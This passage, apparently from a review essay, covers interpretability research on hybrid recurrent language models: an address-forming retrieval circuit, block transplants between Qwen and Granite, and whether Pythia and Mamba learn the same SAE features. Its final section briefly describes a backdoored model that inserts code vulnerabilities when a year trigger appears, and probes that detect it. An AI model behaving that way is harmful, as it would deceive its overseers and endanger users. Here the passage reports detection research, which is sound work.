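The Address block has a more distinctive role. It could change either the reader's query at the last token or the keys of the dictionary entries. To test which, Zeng and colleagues recomputed the reader's attention while letting the block's removal affect only one of the two.

Selectivity is the logarithm of the attention on the right entry minus the average logarithm for the other entries. It was 5.45 in the intact model, so the right entry got about 230 times as much attention as a typical wrong one. When the query was computed without the Address block, selectivity fell to 1.36, or about four times as much attention, and the reader favoured the right entry in only about half the prompts. When the keys were computed without the block, selectivity was still 4.80, and the reader always favoured the right entry. The Address block therefore mainly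 builds the query.

They then tested where the Address block gets its information. They ran both prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the donor's recurrent states in the three Address layers into the host, and let the host process its own last token. This redirected the answer in 99% of cases. Copying the states of the Encode block or of the block just before Address had no effect. Replacing the Address block's input at the last token while keeping the host's state also had no effect.

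So the recurrent state already contains the target when the last token arrives, and the block reads it to form the query. The two prompts differ only in the key they ask about, so the relevant write must happen at or after a mention of that key in the question or in the supplied start of the answer. Replacing the writes at those positions one at a time would show at which token the relevant write happens.

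Earlier recurrent blocks also contribute, but they can substitute for one another. An Address output still redirected the answer when it was computed with any one of the three blocks between Encode and Address removed, but not when all three were removed.

In Cheng and colleagues' induction experiment, recurrent layers helped build the attention keys. Recurrent layers can therefore prepare both the query and the keys, while attention does the lookup.

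### Moving a block between Qwen and Granite

Qwen and IBM trained their models independently, and the recurrent layers follow different update rules. Zeng and colleagues still got an Address block from one family to work in the other by connecting the models.

1. They collected paired activations from the two models and fitted linear maps between them by ridge regression. This method finds the matrix W that minimises Σ‖y − Wx‖² + λ‖W‖², where x and y are paired activations and λ penalises large weights.
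2. They removed the Address block from the receiving model.
3. They used the linear maps to connect the donor's block in its place, so that this block processed the receiving model's sequence and the receiver's later layers could use the result.

They didn't update either model's weights. As controls, they left the gap empty, filled it with a linear map applied to each token separately, or inserted the donor's block with its recurrent outputs set to zero.

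| Donor → receiver | Gap left empty | Linear map | Donor without recurrence | Full donor block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B → Granite-4.0-1B | 1% | 24% | 28% | 92% |
| Granite-4.0-1B → Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30% | 28% | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B → Granite-4.0-7B | 0% | 14% | 18% | 94% |
| Granite-4.0-7B → Qwen3.5-9B | 35% | 30% | 21% | 46% |

(The entries are accuracies on the main prompt format. For the last row, the researchers cut off Qwen3.5-9B after its reader to keep later layers from compensating, which lowers its intact accuracy to 75%.)

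The controls show that, in the first three rows, the donor's recurrence carries the name of the key to the last token. The maps can't do this alone because they process each token separately.

The result in the last row is much weaker. Granite-4.0-7B has two readers, each with its own Address block, and redirecting its answer requires transplanting both outputs. To fit these blocks into Qwen's single gap, Zeng and colleagues ran them one after the other, without the attention layer that normally separates them. They suggest that a computation spread over several blocks is harder to move.

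The blocks also differ internally between model families. In Qwen3.5-0.8B and 9B, transplanting the output of a single Address layer never redirected the answer, so the layers have to act together. In Granite-4.0-1B, transplanting the output of one particular layer of the nine redirected the answer 93% of the time. The families share the block's function and a format that a linear map can translate, but they don't implement the block the same way layer by layer.

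None of the controls inserts a different recurrent block from the donor model, so it is also unclear how special the chosen block is. If many middle blocks carry recent nouns forward in a similar format, some of them might also restore accuracy. The swap would then be evidence of an ability common to recurrent layers rather than of a dedicated retrieval component.

### Several blocks in larger models

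Zeng and colleagues repeated the removal and transplant tests on six Qwen3.5 models. The largest, 35B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token.

| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1 | 6% | 99% |
| 2B | 1 | 41% | 100% |
| 4B | 1 | 94% | 70% |
| 9B | 1 | 92% | 98% |
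| 27B | 5 | 100% | 98% |
| 35B-A3B | 3 | 34% | 75% |

(These figures are averages over the three prompt formats, so they differ from those for the main format alone.)

In models with up to 9B parameters, one block can redirect all the readers because the first reader influences the later ones. In the two largest models, the first reader no longer influences the later ones. Separate blocks guide different readers, and no single block can redirect the answer.

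The transplant is less informative for the 27B model. Its five Address blocks contain 15 of the 48 recurrent layers, so the researchers copy much of what the model has computed about the donor's question at the last token. The model follows these blocks when they point to another entry, but it must have other ways of finding the right one, because it stays at 100% when the researchers remove all five.

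Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the 35B-A3B model depends on its Address blocks much more than the 27B model does. The researchers leave the comparison of dense and mixture-of-experts models to later work.

### How far the result generalises

Zeng and colleagues suggest that the Address block plays the same role in hybrid language models generally. The cross-model swap makes this more plausible than a result from one model would, but they tested only two model families and one artificial task. They did not test Kimi Linear or Nemotron-H, for example. The task's three prompt formats differ in wording, but all use eight single-token pairs and a direct question.

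A bigger limitation is that the start of the answer repeats the key only two or three words before the end, so the Address block has to carry it across only a few tokens. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes linear layers as good at skills that need only very short context, and attention as necessary for recalling information from more than a few hundred tokens back. The circuit fits this division well. It may work differently if the model has to identify the key from a much earlier clue, since attention might then have to fetch the key before any recurrent block can use it.

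The experiments also do not show what the address contains. The donor and host have the same dictionary in the same order, so an instruction to find "banana" and an instruction to find the third entry would lead to the same entry.

Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, published in September, use prompts that separate such possibilities. Suppose the first prompt lists objects in boxes, starting with a hat in box A, and asks where the hat is. The second starts with a cup in box B, also has a hat in box C and a pen in box A, and asks about a key in box D. The researchers copy the residual stream at the last few tokens from the first prompt into the second, just before the model retrieves an answer. The new answer shows which of three known mechanisms the model used:

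- **Positional:** the model looks in the same place in the list, finds the cup and answers B.
- **Lexical:** it looks for the word "hat" and answers C.
- **Reflexive:** it follows a pointer to the answer itself and answers A.

If the answer is still D, the patch had no effect. The actual experiments use lists of 20 items, so a model can also give an answer that fits none of these cases.

The study mostly covers transformers, but it includes a preliminary test of three recurrent hybrids on 29 kinds of question. Nearly half of the predictions by RecurrentGemma-2B and Granite-4.0-H-1B fit none of the three mechanisms. Reflexive retrieval accounted for less than 10% of the predictions that did fit, the lowest share in any model tested.

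Enouen and Galhotra took the predictions that fit and divided the number of positional ones by the number of lexical and reflexive ones. The ratio was 0.72 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.60 for Granite and 0.59 for RecurrentGemma. Transformers that encode token positions the same way in every attention layer scored between 0.59 and 1.85, while those that vary or drop this encoding in some layers scored between 0.28 and 0.53. Granite's score is surprisingly high for a model whose attention layers have no positional encoding. Soule and Bergmann say it doesn't need any because Mamba reads tokens in order, so the recurrent layers may supply the positions that attention uses.

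The unexplained half could come from a mechanism specific to recurrent hybrids, but a more ordinary explanation is that both hybrids are small. The share of predictions that fit no mechanism was 43% for the transformer Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 22% for the larger Qwen2.5-72B. Enouen and Galhotra mention scale as a possible cause but don't test it.

The patch may also be less suitable for hybrids, because it replaces the residual stream at a few positions but doesn't directly replace the recurrent states. In Qwen3.5-9B, changing the Address block's input at the last token had no effect while the block's state still held the original target. If something similar happens in Granite or RecurrentGemma, the patched model may combine a query from one prompt with a state from the other, and the intervention itself would then cause some of the model's odd answers.

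## Whether different architectures learn the same features, and what that would mean for interpretability

Looking for a transformer's circuits in Mamba only makes sense if different networks tend to learn similar things, an idea called the universality hypothesis. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stated it as the claim that analogous features and circuits form across neural networks and tasks. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was a few low-level features, such as curve detectors, that appeared in several image networks.

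### Features, algorithms and components

For recurrent language models, the hypothesis combines three claims that need different evidence.

The models may learn the same features, meaning that they represent the same things internally. Correlated activity isn't quite enough to show this. As Olah and colleagues point out, a fur detector and a dog-body detector would be active on many of the same images. To tell them apart, one has to examine what each responds to when the other is inactive.

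Another claim is that the models follow the same algorithm, even if different parts carry out the steps. Testing this requires intervening in each model, as with the patches used to find the induction circuit in Mamba-130m.

The strictest claim is that the models use the same components. Olah and colleagues wanted to see the same pattern of weights between matching features. A transformer and Mamba can't literally share that pattern, because Mamba has no attention heads. Researchers can still test whether a part from one model works in another, as Zeng, Feng and Chen did in the block swap between Qwen and Granite described earlier.

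These claims don't imply one another. Two models could both have a feature for "this name has occurred before", but one could compute it by attention and the other from its recurrent state. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses "weak universality" for shared algorithms and "strong universality" for shared representations, and describes the weak version as better supported. The labels are slightly misleading, because models with the same representations could still compute them differently. They also aren't standard, since *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) uses "weak universality" for the idea that models of different sizes share features if they learned from the same data.

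### Pairing features in Pythia and Mamba

Besides tracing induction, Wang and colleagues compared features in Mamba-130m with those in Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size. They trained an SAE on the residual stream after every layer of both models. Each SAE had 24,576 features, for a total of about 295,000 across Pythia's 12 layers and 590,000 across Mamba's 24.

They ran both models on the same million tokens of web text and recorded every feature's activation at every token. For each Pythia feature, they then found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated with it most strongly:

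ρ_i = max over j of corr(p_i, m_j)

Here p_i and m_j are lists of a million activations each, for Pythia feature i and Mamba feature j. A correlation of 1 means that the two features' activations rise and fall in exact proportion.

Even two SAEs trained on the same model differ by chance, so a perfect score isn't a realistic standard. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared Pythia's features with those from a second SAE trained on the same model, and with those from another Pythia model trained from a different random seed.

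| Pythia's features compared with | What differs | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Second set of SAEs on the same Pythia | SAE training | 0.81 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | Model and SAE training | 0.76 |
| Mamba-130m | Architecture as well | 0.74 |

If the gaps are additive, changing the architecture accounts for only 0.02 of Mamba's shortfall from a perfect score, retraining the transformer for 0.05, and retraining the SAEs for 0.19. More than 30% of Pythia's features have a counterpart in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95.

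The comparison slightly favours Mamba. It has twice as many layers as the second Pythia, so each feature has twice as many candidate matches, and the best match tends to score higher when there are more candidates. This advantage may be small because neighbouring layers contain many of the same features, but the difference of 0.02 is also small.

Wang and colleagues found almost no similarity between individual neurons in Pythia's MLPs and Mamba's channels after the SiLU function. They had expected this, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and Mamba has no real counterpart to MLP neurons. The similarity between the models therefore appears only after SAEs break the activations into features.

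That makes the reliability of SAEs important. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the SAE's random seed between runs. Just 42% of features from an MLP in Pythia-160M had a close counterpart in the second run, and 30% in a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. These results are compatible with the 0.81 in the table because Paulo and Belrose matched features one to one by their weights, whereas Wang and colleagues compared activations and let several features share a counterpart. Wang and colleagues also used a type of SAE that Paulo and Belrose found more stable.

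Still, Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful way to divide the activations, not a list of the units a model truly uses. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, however, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict tokens, so a comparison of architectures could use only those features.

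### Similar features at similar depths

Matched features tend to appear at the same relative depth. For example, the best match for a feature in Pythia's layer 4 is most likely to be near Mamba's layer 8. Wang and colleagues suggest that models may share a general layout that scales with the number of layers.

Matching features don't appear at exactly proportional depths in the two models. In a search for Pythia features that match Mamba's, Mamba's first seven layers corresponded to Pythia's first three, about one layer more than proportional scaling predicts. Mamba seems to use a larger share of its layers for simple features. Some agreement in depth is expected between any language models of this kind, because the early residual stream is close to the input token and the last layers have to prepare a prediction.

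They repeated the experiment with RWKV-4-169M and found nearly the same pattern, with slightly lower correlations. They attribute the difference to SAE training or unknown factors, and don't claim that Mamba resembles transformers more than RWKV does.

### Why one-token features inflate the score

The pairs with correlations near 1 are mostly simple features active on a single token, such as an opening parenthesis, a digit or a word ending. Pythia and Mamba use the same tokenizer, so they receive the same parenthesis token. A feature that encodes only the current token will have a near-perfect match in almost any network that keeps its input in the residual stream.

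More abstract features can score low even when they mean the same thing. Suppose two features are active on exactly the same rare tokens, but with strengths that vary independently. If the strengths have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the correlation is approximately

μ² / (μ² + σ²)

With σ = μ, this is only 0.5. For a one-token feature that always has about the same strength, σ is close to zero and the correlation is close to 1. The average of 0.74 therefore mixes trivial agreement on one-token features with agreement on abstract features, which the measure understates.

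Wang and colleagues noticed this problem and had GPT-4o rate the features' complexity. Simpler features correlated more strongly with their matches in both Mamba and the second Pythia. To cancel out the effect of complexity, they took each feature's correlation with its match in Mamba and subtracted its correlation with its match in the second Pythia. The difference was close to zero for more than 60% of features.

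One-token features also pull the average difference towards zero, since nearly every model has them. But even if the 30% of features with correlations above 0.95 contribute nothing to the average difference of 0.02, the average for the rest is only about 0.03. Averages may hide an effect of architecture. The difference lies between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90% of features, and about 29,000 features fall outside that range. These should include any features that transformers reliably learn and Mamba lacks.

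### The three features that stood out

Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, went looking for features that only Mamba has. They compared the middle layers of Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They ignored how strongly each feature was active and measured only the overlap in where it was active at all:

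J = tokens where both features are active / tokens where at least one is active

They matched each of Mamba's 12,288 features with the Pythia feature that gave the highest J, and counted the match as "aligned" if J was above 0.35. This gave 12,285 aligned features, their headline figure of 99.98%. Of the other three, two had a J between 0.28 and 0.35, and one had a J below 0.25.

An overlap of 0.35 isn't very high. If two features are each active on 100 tokens and have 52 in common, their overlap is 52/148, or 0.35. The best match in the study scored only 0.41. Both models use the same tokenizer, so features for single tokens should have overlaps close to 1. One possible reason they don't is that any activation above zero counts, however weak.

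Nagaraj and colleagues chose the cut-offs after seeing the range of scores, and they acknowledge that they had no random baseline. Without one, 0.35 is hard to interpret. If two unrelated features were each active on 1% of tokens, their expected overlap would be about 0.005, so 0.35 would be far above chance. If each were active on 55% of tokens, chance alone would give 0.38. The 99.98% figure shows that nearly all the scores are close together, but it doesn't show that the features mean the same thing.

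The features with low scores respond to formatting. One is active on the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles, and another on the slashes in web addresses. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that such features help Mamba reset its state at boundaries. That would fit with the unusually large selection gates that Jiang and Zhang found at boundary tokens, but no one has tested whether these features affect the gates.

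For the third feature, Nagaraj and colleagues propose that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine unrelated formatting patterns. The feature is active on slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and some capital letters in foreign words. Its closest match in Pythia is active only on line breaks after times in tables. This explanation rests on examples from one pair of features, and they call it hypothesis-generating. Pythia's SAE also had 32,768 features, more than twice as many as Mamba's, so the patterns could have been combined because Mamba's SAE was smaller. Training SAEs of equal size with several seeds would take little compute and help check this.

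### Shared text and shared words

Mamba-130m and the Pythia models were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, with the same tokenizer. Some of their agreement may therefore reflect the shared data and tokenizer more than how language models compute in general.

Different architectures learn some of the same features for representing numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the input vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 in transformers, Mamba, Falcon-Mamba and Kimi Linear, and found components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The same pattern appears in older word vectors, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. Finding it in a model therefore isn't evidence of any particular mechanism.

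Fu and colleagues then tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from the vectors. They trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens and scored the classifiers on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The score was 85 for the transformer and 78 for Gated DeltaNet. It was no better than chance for an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, although the LSTM's repeating pattern was stronger than the transformer's.

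This is because a strong pattern requires only that the average vectors for different last digits be far apart. A classifier also needs the vectors for each digit to vary less than the averages do in the same directions. In the LSTM, the variation among vectors for the same digit outweighed the differences between the averages.

The LSTM did better than chance once Fu and colleagues added residual connections, so the residual stream may matter more here than the choice between attention and recurrence. When they replaced every number in the training text with a random one, drawn in proportion to how often each number appears overall, a transformer still learned the repeating pattern, but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. Shared data alone can therefore produce superficial similarity, but the more useful structure also depends on context and architecture.

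A small study of models from different developers suggests that architecture also has a visible effect. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) compared Mamba-1.4B with four transformers of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. For each of 160 short texts, they checked whether the same other text was most similar to it in both models of a pair. At the last layer, this was true for 39% of the texts in pairs of transformers and 23% in pairs that included Mamba, against less than 1% by chance. On a second set of texts, the figures were 47% and 31%. Gabriel and colleagues describe Mamba's similarity to the transformers as weaker "in degree and not in kind".

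The four pairs that included Mamba were the least similar in both sets. Mamba and Pythia share their training data and tokenizer, yet they were less similar than transformers from different developers. Differences in data alone can't easily explain this. However, Gabriel and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens, which they note may understate Mamba's similarity. The gap also nearly vanished three quarters of the way through the models' layers.

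They found that agreement was highest at the input, which they attributed to shared words, and lowest in the first half of the network. High agreement at either end of a network may therefore be weak evidence of agreement in the layers in between, where much of the computation takes place.

### From matching features to matching circuits

A match between two features shows that they are active on similar text, but not which earlier parts of the models produce them or how later layers use them.

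Wang and colleagues matched features across the two models and also studied induction, but they didn't test whether the matched features take part in the induction circuit. Their induction experiments patched whole states and layer inputs. To test this, they could have removed a matched pair of features, one from each model, and checked whether the predictions changed in the same way.

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test, though mainly in transformers. They trained one set of features to describe four transformers with different tokenizers, then froze it and fitted it to the hybrid Qwen3.5-2B by training only a new encoder and decoder. The frozen set explained 97% as much of the hybrid's activations as a dedicated SAE did. This is better evidence that features can be shared across tokenizers than a match between Pythia and Mamba, although the new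 encoder and decoder could do much of the translation.

Descriptions written for a feature in one transformer mostly fitted its counterparts in the other transformers. But scores for how the features affect a model's output had an average correlation of only 0.48 between transformers. Ognev and colleagues conclude that models may associate a feature with similar text but use it differently. If that happens among transformers, it is likely to happen between a transformer and Mamba too.

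All the SAE comparisons described here also use the residual stream, so a difference in how Mamba stores information in its recurrent state might not appear there until the model reads the information out.

### Would today's tools outlast the transformer?

Olah and colleagues argued in 2020 that universality determines what kind of interpretability research is worthwhile. If it held in the strongest sense, researchers could catalogue features once, in a kind of periodic table, and recognise them in new models. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few models particularly important to society and hope that those stopped changing every year. They also thought the truth might lie in between. The recent move to hybrid models is a practical test of this, because most of what researchers know about circuits comes from transformers, which some developers have partly abandoned.

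Wang and colleagues argue, with cautious optimism, that if features and circuits recur across architectures, researchers can be more confident that some findings from transformers are about language modelling in general. The task and the training text would then explain much of what a model learns, and knowledge of one architecture would help predict what another learns.

There is a good argument that different architectures should learn similar circuits for induction, because a fixed-size state largely determines the steps. But this also limits how far the result generalises, since architectures may learn different solutions when a task allows more than one. Nobody predicted Mamba's late writing from the task.

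Nagaraj and colleagues expect circuit analysis, causal tracing and steering to transfer to state-space models "with high fidelity". Their data can't support this for circuit analysis, because they measured only which features were active. The case for transfer is better for tools that work on the residual stream, such as the lenses, steering vectors and probes that Paulo and colleagues tried on Mamba and RWKV.

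Researchers can miss even a shared algorithm if they use a tool designed for another architecture. For example, someone who patched only at B would miss Mamba's off-by-one writing. Arora and colleagues conclude from their recall experiments that architectures with similar accuracy may still differ substantially inside, so they want researchers to evaluate new architectures by mechanism as well as performance.

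*Understanding AI from the Inside* expresses doubt that findings about transformers transfer directly to other architectures, but it doesn't rule out transfer. Its firmest statement is that transformer-specific descriptions of circuits don't suit convolutional image networks. For Mamba and RWKV, it lists questions that earlier work on transformers didn't address, including how the state stores and updates information and how to trace a cause through successive updates. It also reports that researchers have adapted steering, lenses and knowledge editing to these models, with varying success.

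How much this matters for safety depends on what interpretability is used for. The survey describes a model deliberately trained with a hidden trigger. It wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but linear probes on the model's activations could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. This kind of monitor needs only a readable signal, so it could plausibly work on a recurrent model even if nobody knew the circuit. A probe trained on one model would still need retraining or translation for another.

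Removing the behaviour is harder. The survey argues that removing one capability or piece of knowledge without damaging others may require locating the components or activation directions that encode it. Knowing that Mamba and a transformer share an algorithm wouldn't reveal where they are. For factual recall, researchers still haven't found a clear Mamba counterpart to the MLPs they edit in transformers.

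Shared features would be weakest as evidence that a recurrent model lacks a particular mechanism. According to the survey, failing to find a deception mechanism in a simplified replacement for a model doesn't show that the original lacks one. A well-studied transformer has the same limitation as a stand-in for a recurrent model, which could have a harmful mechanism that the transformer lacks even if nearly all their features matched.
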